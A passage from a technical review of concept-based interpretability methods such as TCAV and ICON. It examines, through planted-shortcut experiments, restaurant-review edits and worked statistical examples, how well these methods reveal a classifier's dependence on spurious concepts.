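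On a 101-class image task, Kumar and Ahuja found that the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had a distance of 0.195. Another method picked the right top class for 98.9% of images, but its distance was 0.628. Comparing only the top class can therefore make an explanation look much more faithful than it is.

They also reject tests that delete a concept and measure the drop in output, including one used for directions found without labels. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can produce activations unlike any that normally occur in the network, which makes the network's behaviour unpredictable. This objection is serious at middle layers but matters less for the raw class score at the last layer, which is a weighted sum and so changes predictably even for unusual activations.

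SURF can show that a list of concepts accounts for most of the network's output, which makes it less likely that the list omits an important concept. It can't show that the concepts are named correctly. The network's own output weights get a perfect score, but an auditor can't tell from them which ones respond to rulers. An accurate CAV for rulers would score badly by itself, because no single concept can reproduce all of a classifier's outputs.

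## Experiments with concepts whose importance is known

Several studies have tested TCAV on networks in which researchers had planted or measured the use of a concept. None of the experiments described here compares activations, gradients, relevance and CAVs together on networks that depend on a concept to different degrees, so we have to draw an answer from narrower comparisons.

### Captions on photographs

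The best-known of these tests is in the paper that introduced TCAV. Kim and colleagues added a caption to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right one. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to read the caption, recognise the object, or do both.

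To find out which it had learned, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. If a network had relied on the captions, its accuracy should fall. They then fitted one CAV to each class's photographs and another to its captions, shuffling all the pixels outside the caption, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both were higher in networks trained on noisier captions. The cucumber result is more useful because the score followed a graded change in what the networks had learned. But it rests on four networks, and Kim and colleagues show the match in a chart, with no correlation or error.

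Accuracy without captions is also an incomplete measure of dependence. Let $i$ be $+1$ if the photograph shows a cab and $-1$ if it doesn't. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the caption is "cab", $-1$ if it is another word, and 0 if there is no caption. Suppose the network's score for "cab" is

$$i + 3c$$

and it answers "cab" whenever the score is positive. Without captions it is always right, so the test would suggest that it uses the image. With captions, it follows the caption every time the two disagree. A better test would have put the word "cab" on photographs of cucumbers. TCAV scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the sensitivities to the image and the caption are 1 and 3. Both are positive, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

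Kim and colleagues didn't compare TCAV with simpler scores that use the same labels. Cucumber networks that relied more on the image may well have encoded it better in their late layers, just as late layers in the lens experiment encoded a lens better when the network used it. If so, the linear classifier's accuracy could have tracked dependence without any gradient. The experiment therefore supports the claim that TCAV can detect large differences in dependence, but doesn't show that it does so better than an ordinary probe.

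#### Reading the same networks through saliency maps

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with gradients indirectly. They recruited 50 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them saliency maps from two of the four networks, those with 0% and 100% noise. The maps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and type of map. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, then rated from 1 to 10 how important the image and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If all 300 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 58%. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

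For cabs, all the evidence suggested that the networks relied mainly on the image. But people who saw maps from the network with 0% noise rated the caption as more important, and people who saw maps from the network with 100% noise found no clear difference between the two. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other type did not.

This is good evidence that people struggle to read saliency maps. It is much weaker evidence that gradients lack the information, because people had to judge each map by eye, while TCAV produced a number. The caption was always in a known place, so Kim and colleagues could have added up the saliency inside that strip and compared the total with the rest of the image. They also didn't show participants any TCAV scores, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have read those correctly.

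#### When only experts know what should matter

Planting a concept is useful because TCAV scores are hard to check when the concept's importance is unknown. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. A doctor would not expect this aneurysm to matter at grade 1, but the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, which makes the TCAV result plausible. Still, nobody measured how much the network's output depended on those aneurysms, so the disagreement with a doctor could come from an error in the network or in the CAV.

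### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts with the test that was missing from the caption experiment, adding a misleading signal and checking whether the prediction follows it. One of the inventors of TCAV co-wrote the paper.

They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they could add it to every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s, with five random starts for each condition.

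To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class $j$, and measured how many switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction with signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without signal} \neq j\big)$$

They counted a network as reliant if this score was above 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is a strong measure because it comes from editing the input. But leaving out the networks in between makes the test easier than a real audit, where dependence may be partial. It also means the experiment can show only whether a method separates extreme cases, not whether its score rises with dependence.

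#### Attribution maps on clean and reliant networks

Adebayo and colleagues first tested four kinds of attribution map, which assign a value to each pixel. These were the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive values as it works backwards through the network. They compared each map with an ideal map for a reliant network, in which only the signal matters. They used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means the images are identical.

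In each cell, the first number is the similarity for networks that rely on the tag, and the second is for clean networks shown the same tagged images.

| Map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

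An auditor needs the two numbers in a cell to differ, but on average they differ by only 0.08, so the maps are less useful than the first numbers alone would suggest. For dogs, the gradient maps of clean networks looked slightly more like the ideal map for a reliant network than those of reliant networks did. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network used it.

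Integrated gradients can produce this error because the method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from a baseline image. Adebayo and colleagues used a black baseline, so a bright tag can stand out even if the gradient there is small. Blank areas that the maps share with the ideal map may also explain part of the high similarity for every method.

With blur, the maps seemed to fail even on networks that relied on it. For hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur network on what appears to be the same measure, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

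#### TCAV on the same networks

For TCAV on hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and wrist. A radiologist marked these regions, and Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images for each concept. They also used the artificial signals as concepts. They refitted each direction 100 times and compared the scores of different networks with a statistical test.

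TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when those concepts were tested, and didn't indicate reliance in clean networks. This is a clear advantage over the attribution maps, which highlighted the tag in both kinds of network. But TCAV performed poorly on blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly. The spurious score shows that adding blur changed most of the network's predictions, so TCAV failed to detect a very large effect.

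The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because TCAV used labelled examples of the tag and the maps didn't. An analyst with the same labels could add up the gradient inside the tag's outline and compare that total with the total for a network known to be clean. We also can't say how much better TCAV was, because Adebayo and colleagues report its results as passes and failures of a test but report similarity scores for the maps.

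A more basic problem is that planted signals like these can be tested without CAVs. An auditor who suspects a hospital tag can paste one onto some X-rays and check whether the network's output changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established whether their networks relied on the planted signals. This test doesn't require gradients or access to the network's activations either. CAVs should be most valuable for concepts that are hard to add or remove, and planted experiments provide the least evidence about those.

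#### When nobody suspects the signal

An auditor may not know what to look for, so Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the finger joints, would reveal a problem in a network that relied on the tag. They found no statistically significant difference between those scores and the scores from a clean network. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it means the test would give an auditor no evidence of the problem.

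The attribution maps didn't help much either. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of reliant and clean networks differed, with a similarity of 0.37. But an auditor usually has only one network and can't make that comparison. Two clean networks with different starting weights might also produce rather different maps.

One possible solution is to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and using groups of similar segments as the concept examples. Adebayo and colleagues tried several ways of segmenting the images. The tag got its own segment in only 25% of cases, and the approach was ineffective for stripes and blur. TCAV can't test a concept that segmentation and grouping fail to find.

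Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them that the network might use spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

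| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Warned participants who saw TCAV scores were the only group to reject the reliant network. But their median rating for it was only one point lower than for the clean network, and warned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps also rated it one point lower. The experiment fills part of the gap in the user study by Kim and colleagues, because participants saw TCAV scores. It is only weak evidence that people can act more easily on a named concept with a number than on a map, and any such advantage requires that someone has already named the right concept.

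### Different answers at different layers and positions

Researchers can also use a known dependence to test whether TCAV gives consistent results within a single network. Nicolson and colleagues built a set of synthetic images for this purpose, called Elements, in which the rules connecting concepts to classes are known. They studied three properties of CAVs: inconsistency across layers, entanglement with other concepts, and dependence on position.

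The "cross" concept, which had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, illustrates the first property. A simple rescaling can produce such a reversal. In the earlier two-unit example, doubling one unit's activation and halving its output weight changed the classifier direction's TCAV score from 0 to 1. If the doubling happens between two layers, an auditor gets a score of 0 at the first layer and 1 at the second, even though the network has done nothing with the ruler in between.

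For the mean difference, we can prove that this doesn't happen when the layers are connected by a linear map. Let the second layer be $b = Wa$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $b$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $W^\top g$. The mean difference $m = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ at the first layer becomes $Wm$ at the second. The two sensitivities are therefore equal:

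$$(W^\top g) \cdot m = g \cdot (Wm)$$

In the example, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$ and the sensitivity is 2 at both layers. The sensitivities are equal only if the mean difference keeps its original length, although rescaling it doesn't change their sign. Real networks have non-linear steps between layers, so even mean-difference sensitivities can disagree. But a large disagreement between neighbouring layers would then reflect those steps or sampling error in the direction, rather than possibly just the scale of the units.

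A concept's position in the example images can affect its measured sensitivity because a standard CAV for a convolutional network has a separate weight for each channel at each location. For example, a layer might have one ruler channel and two positions, top and bottom. If all the ruler examples have the ruler at the top, the CAV's direction is $(1, 0)$. If the network uses rulers only at the bottom, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is 0, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network ignores rulers. Examples with the ruler at the bottom would give the direction $(0, 1)$ and a sensitivity of 1.

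Nicolson and colleagues used this weakness as a test by fitting separate directions to examples with the concept in different places. If the sensitivities differ, the network treats the concept differently depending on where it appears. An ordinary gradient map shows where the output is sensitive, but it doesn't separate the ruler's effect from that of other things in the same place. Position-specific directions can do both, so the labels are useful here. However, the auditor needs enough examples for every position, and a single direction fitted to examples from all positions wouldn't show how the effect varies between them.

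### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Text lets researchers measure a model's dependence on concepts that can't simply be pasted into an input. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to rewrite restaurant reviews, changing one aspect and keeping everything else the same. The four aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but keep the criticism of a rude waiter.

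The collection began with 2,299 reviews and grew to 15,089 texts. Five other workers checked each text, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the aspect's label. Abraham and colleagues then trained four kinds of language network, including BERT and GPT-2, to predict a review's star rating. When workers changed a review's description of the food from negative to positive, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 0.75 stars for the same change in noise.

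For every edited pair, the true effect is the change in the network's output, which is a list of probabilities for the five star ratings. An explanation method has to predict this change from the original review. If it predicts $e_i$ for pair $i$, its total error over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f(\tilde{x}_i) - f(x_i) - e_i \big\rVert$$

Abraham and colleagues also measured errors in direction and size separately. The direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes, so a prediction unrelated to the truth scores about 1. The size error compares only the lengths of the two changes. The table shows the results for BERT, where lower values are better.

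| Method | Total error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference of average outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Another review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression of outputs on aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
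| Repeated linear removal | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The first three methods after random prediction use labels and outputs but nothing from inside the network. The difference of average outputs, the simple competitor from earlier, is the average score with the concept minus the average without it. The next method finds another review that already has the desired labels and uses its output in place of the edited review's output. ConceptSHAP divides the output among a set of concepts, and CausaLM trains a new version of the network that can't represent the concept.

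TCAV's total error here is no lower than that of the difference of average outputs, and its direction error is no better than chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods can't beat a simple baseline, and say that more analysis is needed to explain why TCAV performs poorly.

#### Why TCAV's direction error is 1

I think most of the explanation is that the best baselines use the direction of the edit, whether the aspect changed from negative to positive or the other way, and TCAV doesn't. It returns the sensitivity of each star rating to the concept, whichever way the worker edited the review.

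Suppose the true change for one edit is $u$, so the change for the reverse edit is $-u$. If TCAV predicts the same vector $t$ for both, and $\theta$ is the angle between $t$ and $u$, the two direction errors are $1 - \cos\theta$ and $1 + \cos\theta$. Their average is 1, even if $t$ points in exactly the right direction for one of the edits. Real predictions vary a little between the two texts, but TCAV's direction error was still between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four networks, whether they were trained to predict two, three or five rating categories.

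A fairer adaptation would multiply the sensitivity by the change in the concept, for example $+2$ for a change from negative to positive and $-2$ for the reverse. Abraham and colleagues don't report this version, so the direction errors are almost no evidence about the quality of the CAVs.

The result for repeated linear removal supports this explanation. It is the same procedure that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, and it also starts from classifier directions and doesn't know which way the edit went. But what it removes depends on the review. With one direction $v$ of length 1 and a linear upper part, removal changes the output by

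$$-(v \cdot a)(\nabla h \cdot v)$$

This is minus the concept's contribution. If a review praises the food, $v \cdot a$ is positive and removal lowers the rating, and if it complains, $v \cdot a$ is negative and removal raises the rating. The sign is usually right because an edit that starts from praise can only make the food less positive. The direction error of 0.59 for BERT suggests that a contribution suits this test much better than a sensitivity does, even when both use the same kind of direction.

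The advantage doesn't hold for every network. With GPT-2, repeated removal had a direction error of 1.00 for all three versions of the task. The many rounds of removal may have damaged other information in GPT-2, or GPT-2 may represent the aspects differently.

#### Why TCAV's size error is high

TCAV's total error (0.82) and size error (0.78) are nearly equal, which suggests that it predicted almost no change for most edits. If its predictions were close to zero, both errors would be roughly the average length of the true change.

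This also explains why TCAV did better when the networks predicted only whether a review was good or bad. Its total error for BERT fell to 0.31, the same as the regression's and well below the 0.51 for the difference of average outputs. With two categories, many edits leave the prediction almost unchanged, so a method that predicts very small changes is often nearly right. TCAV's lower error is therefore not evidence that it explains those networks better.

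Nothing makes the length of a classifier's weight vector match the size of an edit, so TCAV's output need not have the right scale. A mean-difference direction at its original length would be a more sensible choice, because its sensitivity is a first-order estimate of the change in output. The matched baseline would then use the same labels and gradients, with the sign set by the edit. CEBaB has everything needed for this comparison, but the published results include no plain gradient or relevance scores.

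The edits add some noise. For 176 pairs of edits, two workers received the same review and instruction, and most of the resulting texts differed by at most one star in their final rating. Even a perfect explanation of the network would get some individual edits wrong, because the exact words a worker will choose can't be predicted. The noise affects all the methods equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

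CEBaB shows that concept labels and model outputs give an auditor a strong baseline. Once the labels are collected, they can compare the model's outputs on similar reviews with different labels. This method estimated the concepts' effects better than TCAV did, without access to activations or gradients. Close matches may be harder to find for photographs of lesions, since two lesions can differ in many ways that nobody has labelled.

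### Repairing networks with a known shortcut

More recently, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of repairing image classifiers with a known dependence. Some of the methods use a CAV, while others use the same concept labels without one. This helps to test whether a concept direction is useful for removing the dependence, and is close to the matched comparison that most studies of CAVs lack. The study didn't test TCAV scores as detectors.

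They made two versions of each of four datasets, with a concept that predicted the class during training. In synthetic images of squares, the concept was background brightness. In photographs of faces, it was the opacity of a watermark or the person's gender, and in images of tissue, it was the colouring typical of one hospital. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size naturally correlated with its stage of growth.

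The conditions were deliberately difficult. Each training set except the follicles had only 800 images. In the *symmetric* versions, the concept and the class agreed in 98% of images, leaving 8 exceptions in each class. In the *asymmetric* versions, the concept appeared in half the images of one class and 2% of the other. The networks relied heavily on the concept as a shortcut. On balanced test images from the symmetric squares dataset, accuracy was 51% overall and 2% for the worst combination of class and background.

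Two of the repair methods use a direction $v$ of length 1. *Projection* sets each activation's position along $v$ to that of an average image without the concept. If $z$ is the mean activation of those images, the new activation is

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\,v$$

The *sensitivity penalty* method retrains the network while penalizing large values of $(\nabla h(a) \cdot v)^2$, as Pahde and colleagues did. For both methods, Delzer and Bender fitted $v$ to images from a single class. When the concept and the class agree in 98% of images, a direction fitted to both classes would mostly represent the class.

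Two other methods use the concept labels but no direction. One refits the last layer on a small set in which every combination of class and concept is equally common. The other, Group DRO, retrains the whole network while giving more weight to the combinations it gets wrong. A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images so that the network's prediction changes. A second network, trained on unbiased data, then classifies the edits by whether they changed the true class.

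The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and concept with equal weight. The first column of results gives the mean over all nine dataset versions, and the others give results for two asymmetric versions.

| Method | Uses a direction | Mean of nine | Watermark | Hospital colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | no | 64.7 | 59.4 | 75.4 |
| Refitted last layer | no | 68.8 | 58.2 | 81.8 |
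| Group DRO | no | 71.3 | 64.0 | 81.0 |
| Projection | yes | 75.2 | 65.6 | 81.5 |
| Sensitivity penalty | yes | 78.9 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Edited images | no | 84.1 | 86.6 | 75.4 |

With the same labels, the sensitivity penalty beat Group DRO by an average of 7.6 points and did better in eight of the nine tests. This is some of the best evidence that finding a direction can be a good way to use concept labels. If $v$ were unrelated to the concept, suppressing sensitivity along it probably wouldn't help so much on images that break the correlation.

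The advantage may partly reflect how Delzer and Bender set up the comparison. They acknowledge that they probably weakened the refitted last layer by reusing training images, which left it with only 32 images in most datasets. They also searched over more settings for the direction-based methods, including the layer, the class, and whether to use a classifier or a mean difference. They chose among these settings using only two validation images for each rare combination. Classifying one more of those images correctly raises the average accuracy by 12.5 points, so the choice was partly luck.

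In the hospital-colour experiment, the sensitivity penalty left accuracy slightly below that of the unrepaired network, which can happen when a direction or its settings are wrong. Projection improved accuracy by 6 points. Both methods used concept directions, so accurate labels did not guarantee that a particular way of using them would work.

The edited images gave the best average result, and they require no concept labels for the training images. But their success depended on the second network, which was trained on unbiased data that the other methods didn't use. We therefore can't conclude that editing images makes better use of the same information. In practice, a human expert would have to replace the second network.

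Delzer and Bender also tested whether relevance could replace the concept labels. They calculated relevance scores for the training images, grouped images with similar scores, and inspected the groups to see whether one contained the shortcut. For four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions where the shortcut was gender, they report no repairs based on labels from these groups. Some of the usable groups they did find required extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found them.

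## Correlated concepts and joint tests

Real concepts tend to be correlated, as age, income, weight and blood pressure are in medical studies. An auditor who fits one CAV per concept treats each concept as if it varied independently. Each concept's score then reflects the network's use of whatever correlates with that concept, even if the network does not use the concept itself.

### Income gets credit for sex

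Suppose a network reads brain scans, and one of its activations is

$$h = 0.8 \cdot \text{sex} + 0.6 \cdot \text{noise}$$

Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is independent of the rest. Income has no effect on $h$, but it correlates at 0.5 with sex in the auditing dataset. A single concept explains a share of the variance of $h$ equal to its squared correlation with $h$. That correlation is 0.8 for sex and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ for income, so sex alone explains 0.64 of the variance and income alone explains 0.16.

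We can instead add the two concepts to one regression one at a time and credit each with the extra variance it explains, but the result depends on the order in which we add them.

| Rule | Sex | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Sex enters first | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Income enters first | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
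| Each concept entered last (partial R²) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

Together, the concepts explain 0.64 of the variance. Scoring them separately counts the shared 0.16 twice, and partial R² leaves it out. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each concept's contribution over all orders of entry. Yeh and colleagues relate ConceptSHAP to this idea. The Shapley value treats the concepts symmetrically, but it still assigns 0.08 to income even though income has no effect.

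CAVs can make the problem worse. Let 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners in the dataset be men, which is a correlation of 0.5. If the layer's activations depend on income only through sex, the two income groups differ only in their share of men, so

$$\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}} = (0.75 - 0.25)\,(\mu_{\text{men}} - \mu_{\text{women}})$$

The mean difference for income is half as long as the one for sex and points in the same direction. Scaling both to length 1 makes them identical, so the two concepts have the same sensitivity for every scan and the same TCAV score. With enough labels, this would happen even at a correlation of 0.05, and a significance test wouldn't detect it. Keeping the original lengths is better, since income then gets half the sensitivity of sex, but income's sensitivity should be zero.

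### How ICON divides the variance

Rane and colleagues designed ICON, the method from the lens experiment, to deal with this overlap. It takes one layer's activations, the labels for all the concepts at once, and the outcome the network is meant to predict, such as the diagnosis. It uses no gradients. ICON first rescales every unit and every concept to mean 0 and variance 1.

The first step is *partial least squares*. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with one row per image, and $C$ the table of labels, with the outcome as an extra column. The method looks for a weighted mixture of units and a weighted mixture of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible:

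$$\max_{u,\,v} \; \text{Cov}(Hu,\, Cv) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

With one yes-or-no concept, the best $u$ is the mean-difference direction in the rescaled units, so ICON starts from something very close to a CAV. With several concepts, $u$ is the CAV of a mixture of them. ICON then subtracts from each table what that table's mixture explains and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

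Next, ICON calculates how much of the layer's variance each mixture of units accounts for, and how much of that a linear regression on the concepts can predict. It divides the predicted variance among the concepts by adding them to the regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest squared weight in $v$. Each concept is credited with the extra variance it explains, so the first concept's share includes all the variance it shares with the others.

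In the income example, the weights of sex and income are proportional to 0.8 and 0.4. Sex enters first and gets 0.64, and income gets 0. The remaining 0.36 is the *unexplained share*. In a real audit, a large unexplained share means that an important concept is missing from the list or that the layer encodes it non-linearly. ICON can't distinguish these cases, but it does measure how much a list of concepts leaves out, which neither a probe nor a TCAV score does.

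When ICON is applied to the network's output, which is a single score, it needs only the outputs and the labels. It is then much like the regression of outputs on aspect labels that beat TCAV on restaurant reviews.

### Ninety networks with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of coloured shapes from a known set of causes. They defined 100 concepts. Two were confounders that affected both the image and the outcome, and 13 affected only the image. Another 60 affected neither, but correlated with one of those 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Three affected only the outcome, and 22 were unrelated to everything. One more image attribute carried the genuine signal but had no label, so every method had to use the outcome in its place.

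They trained 90 networks across six versions of the causes and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The true importance of a variable $z$ at a layer was the share of the variance that follows when the program sets $z$ directly:

$$\text{Imp}_{\text{true}}(z) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{do}(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

Here $\text{do}(z)$ means that $z$ is set by intervention, not just observed. In the income example, this gives 0.64 for sex and 0 for income. Errors are total variation distances between the estimated and true shares, so an error of 0 means the estimate is exact.

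At the first of two hidden layers, ICON's median error was 0.33, compared with 0.52 for marginal R², 0.69 for linear probes and 0.75 for the mean-difference CAV. At the second, ICON's median error was 0.23, and the next best method, partial R², had 0.38. ICON also gave little importance to irrelevant concepts. When the correlation increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to these concepts grew by a factor of 7 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. The probes' error at the second hidden layer barely fell when the number of images rose from 25 to 5,000, as we should expect if the error comes from correlation instead of sampling noise.

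These results are good evidence that ICON estimates what it is meant to estimate. They are much weaker evidence about dependence, because the true shares at a hidden layer mostly describe what the layer encodes. The table shows these shares for the version in which the genuine signal had no effect on the outcome.

| Cause | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First confounder | 11% | 35% | 77% |
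| Second confounder | 5% | 18% | 21% |
| 13 concepts that affect only the image | 84% | 46% | 2% |
| Genuine signal | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The network's output hardly depends on the 13 image-only concepts, yet they have 84% of the true importance at the first hidden layer. A score that perfectly measured how much the output depends on each concept would have an error of about 0.8 at that layer, which is worse than the CAV's. TCAV is meant to measure this dependence, so the benchmark would score it poorly for doing so accurately. The true importance shares measure dependence only at the output, where Rane and colleagues couldn't calculate CAV scores. Partial R² was slightly more accurate there than ICON (an error of 0.14 versus 0.16).

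They concede that CAV and probe scores aren't shares of variance, so part of the measured error is a difference of scale. For CAVs, that difference may account for most of the error. They converted TCAV scores so that 0 and 1 both count as full importance, then divided each by the total. With all 100 concepts supplied, the mean-difference CAV had an error of 0.85 at the second hidden layer. Giving all 101 variables (the concepts and the outcome) equal importance would produce an error of at least 0.84, because at most 16 of them have any true importance. So the CAV scores seem to have barely distinguished between the concepts, probably because only a weighted sum separates this layer from the output, which makes every TCAV score 0 or 1. The average sensitivity would have been a fairer baseline, but they didn't include it.

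The simulation also suits ICON's rule for dividing shared variance. All the variables that really affect the image are independent of one another, so whenever two concepts correlate, at most one of them matters. Giving everything to the stronger one is then right. Suppose instead that sex and income both affected the activation equally:

$$h = 0.5 \cdot \text{sex} + 0.5 \cdot \text{income} + 0.5 \cdot \text{noise}$$

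With the same correlation of 0.5, whichever concept enters first gets 0.56 and the other gets 0.19. Chance differences in the sample would determine which one looks three times as important, whereas Shapley values would correctly give them equal shares. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the order as a convention chosen to reduce false positives.

### Skin lesions and inserted artefacts

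The lens experiment also compares ICON with CAVs on real photographs. In the last two layers of the network trained without the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1%, while the other methods gave it 5–12%. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test set increased from 0.30 to more than 0.9, the probe's figure rose steadily, while the CAV scores stayed high and varied without a clear pattern.

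Those percentages are shares of the importance that each method divided among 18 variables (nine artefacts and nine diagnoses). An even split would give the lens 5.6%, so the lower figures may show only that a method failed to distinguish between the variables, which is a different failure from detecting a lens that the network doesn't use.

Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training. They added it to an increasing share of the images that already had a lens, and audited a network that relied on the lens to some extent. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The probe's score followed the correlation between the two artefacts. The mean-difference CAV stayed at about 9%, while the classifier CAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets. Differences in scale are unlikely to explain this variation, because the network was the same each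 time.

Another test used ten networks that depended on the lens to different degrees, because 0% to 90% of the melanomas in their training data had it. Having the lens in the test images raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point for the 10% network and by 7 points or more for the 90% network. On the same audit photographs, the importance ICON assigned to the lens rose from about 0 to 0.44, while the other methods' scores changed by 0.02 to 0.15. Before conversion to shares, the scores from the probe and the mean-difference CAV also rose, but mostly between the clean network and the 10% network, so they could show that the lens mattered but hardly how much.

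Among the artefacts that occur naturally in ISIC 2019, ICON attributed 9.8% of the variance in the last layer before the output to camera reflections, 3.4% to band-aids, 3.0% to skin markers and 2.8% to red colouring. Only reflections and red colouring carried through to the output. Rane and colleagues don't single out rulers, which seems reassuring for the auditor.

But a small share of variance doesn't have to mean weak dependence. If a concept appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the images and independently shifts the score by $\delta$, it contributes a variance of

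$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^2$$

Suppose a ruler raises the score by 3 and the rest of the score has variance 1. Rulers then explain 69% of the variance if half the photographs have them but 8% if only 1% do, even though the network and the effect of a ruler are the same. Only 260 of the 25,331 photographs have a ruler label, so an auditor should look at the size of the effect as well as the share of variance it explains, or collect an auditing dataset with more rulers.

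#### How a real shortcut can disappear

ICON's rule can also hide a shortcut behind the outcome. Let a network's melanoma score depend equally on a lens and on a genuine feature of the lesion:

$$s = \frac{\text{lens} + \text{feature}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both have variance 1 and are independent, so the lens causes half the variance of the score. If the diagnosis has a correlation of 0.65 with each of them, its correlation with the score is 0.92, higher than the lens's 0.71. The diagnosis therefore enters first and explains 85% of the variance, and the lens adds only 2%. An auditor would conclude that the network had learned to recognise melanoma and barely used the lens.

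If the lens and the diagnosis were uncorrelated in the auditing dataset, the lens would enter first and get its full 50%. The graded test came close to this, with a correlation of only 0.30 in its audit photographs, so it doesn't show that ICON would find the shortcut in data where the lens predicts melanoma as strongly as it did in training. An auditor is most likely to have data of that kind, where the strong correlation causes both the probe's false alarms and ICON's misses.

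### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks that read brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One was trained to identify people who binge-drink. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in its output to sex and almost none to drinking itself. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (chance is 50%). The drop supports the finding that sex was the main shortcut. A linear probe had also ranked sex highly, but it ranked the outcome and several health measures highly too, so it was much less specific.

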